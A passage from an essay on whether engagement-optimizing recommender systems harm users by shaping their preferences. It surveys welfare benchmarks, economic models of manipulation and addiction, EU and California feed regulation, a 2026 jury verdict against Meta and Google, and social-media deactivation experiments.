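People also have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. They add that one of the two of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. He would be better off with a recommender that changed his taste than with one that kept it the same.

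This benchmark can distinguish the jazz listener from the outrage viewer if she wanted to broaden her taste and he didn't want to become angrier. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a service could show people the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether these match how they see themselves. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy.

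Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, provide a way to work out whether someone would choose a new taste. In their model, people adopt worldviews that affect how they judge their experiences. When considering a change, they give some weight to how they see things now and some to how they would see things afterwards. If λ is the weight on the present worldview, the new life is worth

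(1 − λ) × (its value by the new worldview) + λ × (its value by the present worldview)

For the viewer, switching to outrage is worth (1 − λ) × 45 + λ × (−45), or 45 − 90λ cents a day. Keeping their present taste is worth 30 cents a day. The viewer would therefore choose the change only if λ, the weight they give their present taste, is less than one sixth.

For a viewer who already has the new taste, going back to documentaries is worth 30 − 60λ cents and staying with outrage is worth 45, so they never choose to go back. Someone with λ at 0.5 would refuse to acquire the taste, but would also refuse to give it up if a platform instilled it anyway. The fact that steered users don't want their old tastes back is therefore no evidence that they would have agreed to lose them.

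Meta-preferences can mislead as well. A man from a family of serious musicians may be ashamed of liking pop songs, and a service that acted on his shame would take away a harmless pleasure. Ashton and Franklin note that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. They also accept that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences. The outrage viewer could come to believe that angry videos make him better informed, and would then approve of his taste for them.

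*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* gives these attitudes a more limited role. It argues that whether people identify with a change in their preferences can help refine welfare rankings that rest on other grounds. That seems sensible, especially if researchers record people's attitudes before the platform can influence them.

### Life without the platform

Tastes change even without a recommender, so it may be unfair to compare someone with the person they were a year ago. Another benchmark is the preferences they would have developed without the system. The random-feed "safe shift" was an attempt to estimate those preferences.

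Suppose the viewer was getting tired of documentaries anyway and, without steering, would by now value them at 2.5 cents a minute and outrage at 2. Judged by those preferences, 30 minutes of documentaries would give the viewer a net benefit of 15 cents a day, while 45 minutes of outrage gives them none. The viewer has lost 15 cents a day and the platform has gained the same amount, so the change is a pure transfer.

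Under this benchmark, the platform is responsible only for what it changed, which is a strength. But a person's natural path can be a bad one. If a lonely man would have drifted into gambling without the app, his preferences as a gambler are a poor guide to whether the app helped him. Carroll and colleagues point out that using this benchmark means giving up on systems that help people improve on their natural path, as tutors and therapy chatbots are supposed to do.

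It's also hard to say what life without the platform would be like. If one person leaves, their friends still use it and talk about what they saw there. Someone who has used feeds since the age of 12 has no adult tastes that formed before they started.

### Well-being

All these benchmarks rely on some version of what the person wants. We could instead look at how their life is going, including their mood, sleep, health and friendships. This can reveal harms that preference-based benchmarks miss. The viewer may be willing to pay 3 cents a minute to keep watching outrage, yet be sleeping badly and arguing with their family.

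The would-be poet is a counterexample here too. If he knows that writing will make him unhappy and still wants to do it, a system that steers him into a cheerful office job improves his mood but frustrates his greatest ambition, and it's not obvious that he is better off.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found in a laboratory experiment and surveys that happiness and satisfaction don't capture everything that matters to people's welfare. They also found that choices can be a poor measure of welfare, because the act of choosing may cause guilt, pride or anxiety. Someone might accept a video call from a relative only because refusing would make them feel guilty, when they would have preferred not to get the call at all.

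*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines well-being with a person's own judgement. It distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from flourishing, which it ties to commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Openness to revision helps in judging a feed. The jazz listener can easily change her mind if she can still enjoy rock, but the viewer who now finds documentaries dull would get less from going back to them.

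A similar approach in behavioural economics tries to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticizes the search for these "purified" preferences. The approach is hard to apply to the viewer because preferring one kind of video to another isn't a mistake in reasoning. Even if we corrected all the viewer's false beliefs, their tastes before and after the change could still differ.

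Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't choose the right standard from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe either a harmful change or a welcome one. If we relabeled the outrage videos as physics lectures, every figure in the table would stay the same, but many people would say the viewer had improved.

I don't think this makes every benchmark equally good. Later preferences are the least reliable when the platform may have produced them, because the person would then approve of the change whether or not it was good for them. The case for a loss is strong when someone's earlier preferences, their earlier wishes about how they would change, and their well-being all count against the change, and only their new taste supports it. If people became angrier, slept less and had never wanted to become like that, their enthusiasm for the next video would be a poor defence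 of the change. Where the other benchmarks conflict, as they may for the jazz listener, the fifth premise of the extraction argument is much harder to establish.

### Steering people without their consent

Suppose a video service secretly trains a viewer to enjoy cooking at home. The viewer is better off judged by either their old or new preferences, eats better, and had always hoped to become a good cook. The change is a gain on every benchmark above, but some people would still object to what the service did.

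One explanation, from Ashton and Franklin, is that people care about how their preferences change as well as which preferences they end up with. Someone may be happy to develop a taste by reading and experimenting, but resent an outsider who deliberately produces the same taste in them. Ashton and Franklin call the outsider's influence manipulation because it happens without the person's permission and reduces their autonomy.

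Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin side with those who say that people can know they are being manipulated, and even understand how, and still be victims of it. Disclosure may therefore do little to restore control, even though secrecy makes manipulation harder to resist, since people can't argue with an influence they don't know about. When Cheng and colleagues tested AI labels on chatbot advice, the labels did not weaken the advice's influence.

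Consent seems more important than openness. A service could ask people before it changes their tastes, and Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. But to ask properly, the service would have to know how each recommendation will affect a person, and hardly anyone would answer a question before every video. It would be more practical to ask people's permission to move their tastes in a general direction, such as learning to enjoy jazz, and let them withdraw it later.

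Requiring consent for every influence would go too far. Friends play us songs without asking whether we want our taste in music to change, and few people think this wrongs us. One difference is that a friend usually chooses a song because we might enjoy it, while an engagement-optimizing platform chooses a video for the revenue it will bring. Another is that the platform, unlike a friend, can first test its choices on a million other people.

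*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) analyzes manipulation using the standard economic concept of an externality, an effect on someone else that prices don't reflect, such as pollution. It defines a "manipulation externality" as a case where one agent's action strategically changes another's preferences in a way that alters how they rank the options they can afford. The definition leaves out changes that nobody strategically induced, which could exclude feedback loops that narrow people's tastes without any planning. It also seems to include a music teacher who carefully plans lessons to make a pupil love Bach, so it needs some further condition about consent or purpose.

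I think a platform can wrong people by steering them for its own profit without their consent, even if they gain from it, but that wrong is different from extraction. The secret cooking lessons may be manipulation, but they extract nothing, because the viewer gains from them. If a company tells users that its casino app will try to make them love gambling, and they agree to it, the company might manipulate nobody and still leave them much poorer.

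## Conditions under which shaping helps or harms the user

The fourth and fifth premises of the extraction argument are that the platform gains from shaping its users and that the users lose. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which both can happen, but a modest change in circumstances leaves the user better off instead. Users' tastes stay the same in these models, so their gains and losses don't depend on whether we judge by old tastes or new ones.

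### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that knows which of its products look better than they are. Their longer working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the details.

Each product is either good or bad, and the user starts with an estimate of the chance that it is good. Someone using a bad product may discover its flaws at any moment. A good product never disappoints, so the longer nothing goes wrong, the more the user trusts the product. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something, such as an attractive design or costs that arrive late, hides their flaws for a while. After that, the user can discover the flaws as usual.

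The platform offers one product at a time and charges exactly what the user thinks it is worth, since a higher price would lose the sale and a lower one would bring in less money. At first, when neither side knows which products are glossy, the user's estimates are right on average, so the user breaks even. The platform offers the most trusted product until that product disappoints, then moves to the next.

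Then the platform acquires data on similar people and learns which products start out glossy. The user knows that some products do but doesn't realize that the platform can tell which ones, so the user infers nothing from what it offers.

Suppose a good product is worth $1 a day and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are bad, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user will pay 50 cents a day for any of them. A product that the platform knows isn't glossy has a two-in-three chance of being good, so at first the user pays 50 cents a day for something worth 67 cents a day on average. A glossy product is always bad, so the user pays 50 cents a day for something worthless.

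Whether the platform offers a glossy product or one without gloss depends on how long the gloss lasts. The price rises as the user's trust grows and drops to zero when the user discovers a flaw. If the gloss hardly ever wears off, the price of a glossy product climbs from 50 cents towards 67, whereas a product without gloss has a one in three chance of being bad and getting caught, so the platform pushes the glossy product. If the gloss wears off within days, the user soon discovers the flaw in every glossy product, and the platform earns more by steering people away from them.

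Acemoglu and colleagues proved that users gain from the platform's knowledge if gloss fades fast enough and lose if it lasts long enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases. The theorems may not cover some durations in between. When gloss lasts, total surplus falls, so users lose more than the platform gains. This meets the definition of extraction, even though the only problem is that users have a mistaken belief about quality.

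A larger catalogue can leave users worse off, even though more choice normally helps buyers, because the platform chooses which product to push. In the example, where one product in four is glossy, a platform with two products has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that adding a product lowers users' welfare if gloss lasts, the platform already has enough products, and users start with similar and fairly uninformed estimates of all of them.

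The result depends on the user not being suspicious. A fully rational user could treat any offer other than the most trusted product as a trick. The platform then couldn't use its knowledge, so the user would avoid the harm but also lose the help. A free feed also has no price to raise, although viewers could lose time instead, by spending more of their evening on a channel that keeps promising more than it delivers.

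### Sessions that last too long

The user in that model is wrong about the product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead consider people who know what they are getting and still take too much of it, like a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty may make the guest's evening worse.

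In their model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to open the app, but an impulsive part can carry the user on to the next item before the deliberate part has a say. Let v be the average value of an item while the user is still interested, and W the value of spending that time on something else. After each item, the user remains interested with probability q. With probability p, the item triggers the impulse to see another one whether or not the user is still interested. The averages for one visit are

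net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the ones they watched only because they couldn't stop. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
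| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement is highest at 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this always happens when the platform can vary only p. A company running A/B tests would see use rise steadily and then collapse as some of its heaviest users quit. The company couldn't tell from session length whether people were staying because the content was good or because they couldn't stop.

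Some appeal to impulse can be good for people, because gripping content is often also more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 times p in the same example, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. The number of items increases throughout, so engagement is a good guide to value only until p reaches 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and mistakes long sessions for proof that they are. An ad-funded platform would have a reason to lengthen sessions even without that mistake, because moving from the first row of the table to the fourth would give it 50% more items to put ads beside. The user would lose the whole value of the visit.

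The user can't do worse than zero, though, because they can foresee a bad visit and not open the app. Acemoglu's user lacks this protection because they see no reason to turn the product down, even though they could.

### What the user would do otherwise

In that model, the value of the alternative, W, is a single number. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), the alternative can tempt people too. Every option has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value, which affects only whether they choose it. People pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The table uses invented numbers for the paper's examples and gives enrichment a quarter of the weight.

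| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video about language models | 10 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 8 | 6.00 |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

A person who would otherwise gamble will ignore a video about language models and gamble, for a payoff of 0. A science show is tempting enough to keep them watching, which raises their payoff to 6. A student who ought to be revising is better off being offered the dull video about language models, because they will turn it down and go back to work, for a payoff of 9. Adding cat videos to the list lowers either person's payoff to 1. An extra recommendation can do unlimited damage in this model, whereas in standard models of choice it can't hurt because people can ignore it.

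Anwar and colleagues proved that the best policy for the user is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the user's likely alternative. In simulations with 1,000 users, this policy beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone and by temptation alone. When the alternatives were worse than the platform's items, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from those alternatives. An engagement-optimizing feed can therefore benefit someone who would otherwise be gambling.

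They also tested the method on 32 million real ratings from the film site MovieLens. The site has no record of what people chose from a list of recommendations, so they simulated the choices, and they assumed that ratings measured enrichment. The method hasn't yet been tested with real people, who could reject its recommendations. A commercial platform would also have little reason to use it for the student, since that would mean recommending something dull in the hope that the student leaves.

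### Rivals for the same evening

Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim's *Addictive Platforms* (2023) gives conditions under which competition between platforms harms users, even though it offers them alternatives. In the model, platforms choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once someone has joined, each further minute of attention is more rewarding.

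Suppose someone has two free hours every evening. If there is only one app, it may get both hours anyway, so making it more addictive would only make people less willing to join. If two apps get an hour each, either can take time from the other by becoming more addictive. When both do it, they still get an hour each, and the user is left with two worse apps. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the platforms, in which the harm falls on the user.

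The harm arises when attention is scarce, because a platform can then gain users' time only by taking it from another. Ichihashi and Kim found that limiting how long people can use platforms may make the platforms less addictive and users better off, since there is less time to compete for. Letting platforms charge can also help, because it gives them a reason to make their service worth joining.

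In Cao and colleagues' model, by contrast, competition made platforms experiment less on their users. Both results make sense, because competition discourages a platform from boring users now to increase their viewing later, but not from hooking them now.

### An exploited worker who comes out ahead

Being predictable isn't always a disadvantage. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker a share of each success and can change the share over time. The worker is a mean-based learner, who nearly always picks the level of effort with the highest total payoff so far. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, the employer does best by offering a fixed share for a period and then paying nothing. The worker keeps making an effort for a while because the earlier, well-paid rounds still count towards that effort's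 total payoff.

In this invented example, a success is worth $1 to the employer.

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 |
| Moderate | 60% | 18 cents |
| Full | 100% | 48 cents |

If the employer must stick to one contract, the best choice is to pay nothing and collect an average of 30 cents a round. Paying 60 cents per success would get moderate effort but leave the employer only 24 cents, and paying 75 cents would get full effort and leave 25 cents. If the employer instead pays a fraction over 75 cents for 800 rounds and then nothing for 200, the worker makes full effort while the pay lasts and moderate effort after that.

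| Contract | Employer earns | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed contract, 1,000 rounds | $300 | $0 |
| Changing contract, rounds 1–800 | $200 | $216 |
| Changing contract, rounds 801–1,000 | $120 | −$36 |
| Changing contract, total | $320 | $180 |

The worker loses $36 by reacting too slowly when the pay stops, but is still $180 better off than under the best fixed contract. The employer could afford to pay generously early on only because it expected unpaid work later. A worker with no swap regret would stop working as soon as the pay stopped, so the employer could not do better than the fixed contract. It would therefore offer that contract, and the worker would earn nothing.

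Guruganesh and colleagues proved that both sides gain in a substantial set of cases, but the worker does worse in many others. In their example, the employer earns 25% more than under the best fixed contract, and the worker ends up with almost nothing. Two fixed contracts tie as the most profitable for the employer, and under one of them the worker would have earned about a sixth of the value of a success in every round, after subtracting the cost of effort. So whether the worker loses anything depends on which of the two the employer would otherwise have chosen.

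The employer also has to know when the relationship will end. If the job in the example ended unexpectedly after round 800, the employer would have $200 instead of the $240 it could have made with the fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the advantage over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the end date becomes more uncertain. Platforms rarely know when a given user will leave, which should limit this strategy. The strategy also fits video makers who receive a share of ad revenue better than it fits viewers, though an app that is excellent for a year and then fills up with ads would be doing much the same thing.

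### Does the threat of leaving discipline a platform?

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models users whose good and bad experiences add up to a level of satisfaction, which determines how likely they are to open the app again. Each item earns the app some revenue and raises or lowers satisfaction, and the most profitable items may be the most annoying. "Friction" in this model means that users who have drifted away are less likely to return, not that leaving is difficult.

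An app earns more from users who come back easily, but it may also treat them worse. In one of the paper's examples, a moderately satisfied user has a 60% chance of opening the app in the next period, a delighted user has a 99% chance, and a dissatisfied user never returns. A dollar earned one period later is worth 90 cents to the app. The table adds the assumptions that an ordinary visit earns $1 and that the app can give up $4 once to delight the user, or take an extra $4 once and lose them.

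| The app's plan | Total revenue if people who drift away return easily | Total revenue if they never return |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user moderately satisfied | $6.40 | $2.17 |
| Give up $4 once to delight the user | $5.91 | $5.17 |
| Take an extra $4 once and lose the user | $5.00 | $5.00 |

An app benefits most from keeping users only moderately satisfied if they return easily after leaving, but very satisfied if they would never return. Calvano and colleagues found that this effect occurs only when users are already fairly likely to keep using the app, because otherwise the app can't raise engagement enough to justify the effort.

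Small changes to the example can reverse the result. Suppose delighting the user costs $5 instead of $4, and exploiting them brings in an extra $5. If users who leave never return, the app would now make $4.17 by delighting them and $6 by exploiting and losing them, so it exploits them. Calvano and colleagues show that for users like these, when revenue and experience are linearly related, the app's best policy is either to hold satisfaction at a level where engagement jumps or to run it down indefinitely by doing whatever earns the most.

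The threat of exit therefore disciplines a platform only if a lasting relationship is worth more to it than a quick profit. Patience makes this more likely. If the app values a dollar next period at 95 cents and delight costs $4, it will delight even the users who return easily, because that yields a total of $15.81, against $12.40 otherwise. But in the earlier example of a viewer steered away from what they liked, a longer horizon made steering profitable.

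Push notifications make it easier to win people back, which Calvano and colleagues treat as lower friction. In their model, this can weaken the app's reason to satisfy people in the first place. The model also takes satisfaction as given. A viewer who has come to like outrage videos may be highly satisfied by them and very unlikely to leave, and the risk of losing that viewer would then give the app a reason to serve only the new taste.

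### What the models have in common

The models disagree about whether users lose because they make different assumptions about four things.

| Model | Does engagement track value? | How long users' errors last | Exit | Platform's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Not for glossy products | Until the gloss fades and a flaw shows | Easy, but users see no reason to leave | Indefinite, with later profits discounted |
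| Kleinberg and colleagues | Up to a point | Until the impulse passes | Easy between visits, hard during one | One visit |
| Anwar and colleagues | Only if tempting items are also enriching | One choice, but users can repeat it | Always possible, but the alternative may be worse | Many rounds |
| Ichihashi and Kim | Addictive features raise use and lower value | Users make no lasting error | Users can decline to join | One period |
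| Guruganesh and colleagues | Effort continues after the pay stops | Up to the whole unpaid period | The worker can stop making an effort | A known end date |
| Calvano and colleagues | Return visits track past satisfaction | No error needed | Possible at any time, and returning may be hard | Indefinite, with later profits discounted |

Whether users can tell that they should leave matters more than how easily they can leave. In Kleinberg's model, users foresee how a visit will turn out, so the app can take all the value of the visit but no more. Users in Acemoglu's model can leave just as easily, but they can't always tell that they should, so the platform can leave them worse off than if they had never used it.

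A long planning horizon doesn't have a consistent effect either. It gives a platform time to profit from deception that works slowly, but it also makes a satisfied user more valuable. If users discover their mistakes within days, a platform that plans for years has little to gain from fooling them. Users are most at risk when the platform plans for years and their mistakes also take years to discover.

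None of these modeling papers measures where a real platform falls on any of the four conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues call for empirical work on how common this kind of manipulation is. The models are most useful for working out what an intervention would have to change.

### Changing what the system rewards

Rewarding a recommender for what people say they value, instead of what they click on, should bring engagement closer to value. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. This seems likely, since rating takes more thought. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra information of this kind could help a platform identify content that people can't stop watching. Researchers have tried ranking by stated preferences on a real feed, with some success.

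Ratings alone aren't enough, however, because people may ignore a service that recommends only what they rate highly, as the would-be gambler ignored the video about language models. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one author rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched after four months. The author eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

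Another approach rewards the system when users disengage. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) gave a recommender two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when they refuse. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs too long.

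Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender only maximized engagement, the users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly ended up using the platform compulsively. Adding the second module reduced this, but over time many users left the platform altogether, which no company would accept. Letting each module also learn from the other's feedback produced more stable, moderate use, and the researchers report that it didn't reduce engagement. If that held for real people, it would remove the main commercial objection to such a system. But the users were programs with simple rules for forming habits, and some remained addicted in the harder settings.

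Changes to the interface can directly affect the impulse to continue. In the example from Kleinberg's model, suppose that switching off autoplay lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5. The visit would be three items shorter, and its value to the user would rise from 1 to 4. For someone watching content that never triggered the impulse, the same change would only add a small nuisance. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that a company can't judge autoplay or enforced breaks separately from the content they apply to.

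### Feeds without personalization

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can then opt out of personalization without leaving the platform.

Acemoglu's model helps explain why a feed without profiling could help or harm users. Without data about a person, the platform has a harder time working out which products will fool them. But if a bad product's misleading appeal would have faded quickly, the platform would have used the data to steer the person away from it, and they lose that help. Even without profiling, a feed can show everyone whatever fools most people.

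People also have to choose the option, and those most likely to do so already know that they have trouble resisting the feed. Kleinberg's users know this, but they could also protect themselves by staying away. Acemoglu's users most need protection but don't know that anything is wrong. A rule that changes the default would reach both groups.

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) forbids platforms to show minors feeds built from their past behaviour unless a parent gives verifiable consent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the law turns personalization off by default and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. By 2027, platforms must also assess whether their users are minors.

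The time limit resembles the remedy in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where addictive features become less profitable when users have less time available. But a one-hour limit might cut off a session that was worth having, and a teenager who reaches the limit on one app can open another. Parental consent gives the decision to someone who isn't feeling the impulse but who may know very little about the feed.

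Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what a teenager sees is speech protected by the First Amendment. In a preliminary ruling on 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's main provisions while the case continues, because he found that the companies were unlikely to win. He accepted that deciding to ban self-harm content expresses a value, but wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, he said, a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good.

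The judge's comparison of feeds to mirrors doesn't refute the third premise of the extraction argument, though that premise would be false if feeds only reflected people's tastes without changing them. He was deciding whether a company expresses a message through its ranking, and he didn't need to decide what the ranking does to people's tastes. The comparison is also incomplete, because the same tastes can produce opposite feeds, as in the three-post example.

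A feed that perfectly reflects users' behaviour could still harm them by wasting their time, even if their tastes never change. In Kleinberg's model, the platform reflects what people do, which is partly impulsive. Such a feed would show cat videos to the student in Anwar's example because the student picks them.

### A verdict for one plaintiff

Courts can also change a platform's incentives by making it pay damages for harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their apps. The plaintiff, K.G.M., said the companies had built their services to encourage compulsive use, and that this had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay two thirds, according to Computer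 Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*.

Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, constant notifications and algorithmic amplification rather than on other people's posts. This mattered because Section 230, a US law, usually shields platforms from liability for their users' content.

The jury found the companies negligent towards one person. The compensation reflects her injuries, and the punitive damages are meant to punish the companies. Neither figure measures what the companies earned from her or what an average user gains or loses, and the jury didn't have to decide whether her tastes had changed. Someone who sues over serious harm is also unlikely to be a typical user. The verdict supports the claim that careless design can badly hurt some people, but it is very weak evidence about user surplus as a whole.

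The case was also unresolved when Computer Weekly reported on it, because both companies were appealing. K.G.M. was the first of about 1,600 plaintiffs in coordinated lawsuits, and lawyers treat early trials like hers as tests of how juries respond to the evidence. Later juries could decide differently, or the companies could settle. Meta's August agreement with state attorneys general dealt with government claims. A New Mexico court fined Meta $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, but that case concerned a different kind of harm.

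The effect on incentives depends mostly on how many claims succeed. Meta's share of the K.G.M. award was about $4 million, which it earned from advertising roughly every nine minutes in the second quarter of 2026. If all 1,600 plaintiffs won the same amount and Meta paid the same share, it would owe about $6.4 billion, or ten days of advertising revenue. A cost of that size could make some features unprofitable, particularly those that add a few minutes of viewing for most people but seriously harm a small number.

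## Measured benefits and costs to users

Economists have mostly measured what ordinary users gain or lose by offering them money to give up a service. Those payments measure the value of the whole service. The value of personalization is only the part people gain from having a feed that fits them. The extraction argument depends on a third quantity, what people gain or lose when the service changes their preferences.

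Suppose a woman would have to be paid $50 to give up a video app for a month, but only $35 to give up a version that showed everyone the same videos. The whole service is worth $50 to her, and the personalization is worth $15. If the app has also made her lose interest in books, neither figure includes that loss. That loss may even have raised the $50 figure, because she now has less to do without the app.

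### Paying people to leave Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which some people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment.

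The median participant valued four weeks of Facebook at $100, yet participants felt better, on average, without it. They may have valued it for reasons other than their mood, such as getting news of a friend's new baby. They may also have misjudged what life without Facebook would be like. There is some evidence for this, since people who had deactivated Facebook valued it less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues say this drop suggests that the usual measures overstate what users gain.

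Hunt Allcott and others reported in 2025 on mood in the much larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. Both average improvements were small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

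### Quitting alone and quitting together

In these experiments, most of a participant's friends stayed on the service. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) also measured what US college students would want if their fellow students quit at the same time.

The researchers first had to find the lowest payment each student would truly accept to deactivate an account for four weeks. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum. The offer fell after each acceptance and rose after each refusal, until the student's price lay within a $20 range. A computer also drew a random sum. If it was above the price of the student selected at a university, that student would receive the computer's sum rather than their own price. Exaggerating therefore couldn't raise anyone's payment, and it might lose them an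 offer they would have liked to accept.

The researchers used this method in three situations:

1. The student quits and everyone else stays.
2. The student quits after the researchers have offered all the other participating students at the university money to quit. The researchers said they expected about 90% of participants to comply with a deactivation.
3. One randomly selected student decides whether all the participating students, including themselves, will deactivate.

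In the third situation, students first chose between a shutdown and no shutdown, with no money involved. Those who chose the shutdown then said whether they would still want it if they were paid to keep the accounts active. A student who turned down $60 valued the shutdown at more than $60. The researchers promised to pay each of the other students just enough to make up for losing the app, so the student making the choice didn't have to worry about harming them. If that student went back to the app, the shutdown would end for everyone, so nobody could switch off other people's accounts and keep their own.

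The authors give the published averages in a later policy brief, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users quit alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Users quit when others are also offered money | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone quits, judged by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone quits, judged by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

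The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The sign changes in the third row because the comparison is different. If a campus without TikTok is set at zero, the average user on a campus where everyone uses it is at −$24. Quitting alone would cost that user another $55, leaving them at −$79. They keep using TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79, although they would prefer a campus without it. For Instagram, the corresponding figures are −$6 and −$53.

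The usual measure of surplus compares using the app with being the only person who doesn't, so it counts not being left out as a benefit of the app. The measure based on a joint shutdown instead uses a comparison in which nobody has the app. Bursztyn and colleagues call the result a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish didn't exist.

This trap can occur without any change in people's tastes. Bursztyn and colleagues point out in their 2024 working paper that even people who are fully rational and have no self-control problems can fall into it. The trap comes from other people's use, so a negative surplus here is not evidence for the third premise of the extraction argument.

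A platform could still profit from making the trap worse. The researchers suggest that posts that disappear after a short time may make people more afraid of missing something, and they favour restricting features that do this. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that similarly concludes that platforms can keep users by making it worse to leave than to stay. Either strategy could harm users without changing what they like to watch.

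The students' explanations partly support this. Among Instagram users who would have preferred a world without it, 76% mentioned fear of missing out as a reason for staying. Among the equivalent TikTok users, 40% mentioned this fear and a third mentioned addiction.

### How far to trust the negative figures

The sample was far from representative. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and the final samples had 371 and 235 users. Instagram users who refused seem to have liked the platform more, since 39% of them would have preferred a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. More than half of the Instagram users wanted to keep Instagram on campus, but those who wanted it gone felt strongly enough to make the average negative.

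The campus-wide shutdown never took place. The researchers had said they would carry it out if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, but they didn't reach that share at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. On average, participants in the Instagram study put the chance that enough students would join at about 45%. Participants who thought it more likely didn't value the platform any more highly, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative result.

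Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about map apps, to check whether people would pay to shut down anything a technology company makes. Users valued maps positively even when everyone would lose them, but less than when only they would lose them. Few people feel left out because they don't have Google Maps, so part of the drop for social media may come from a general dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. The drop for Instagram was significantly larger than the drop for maps, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

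TikTok users' answers were also hard to reconcile. When the choice had money attached, 60% preferred the campus shutdown, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% preferred the shutdown and 57% preferred a world without the app. A four-week break with classmates differs from permanent removal, which may explain some of this. Still, TikTok had the more negative dollar value even though a smaller share of its users wanted to be rid of it, which is a reason to trust the gap between quitting alone and quitting together more than the exact amounts.

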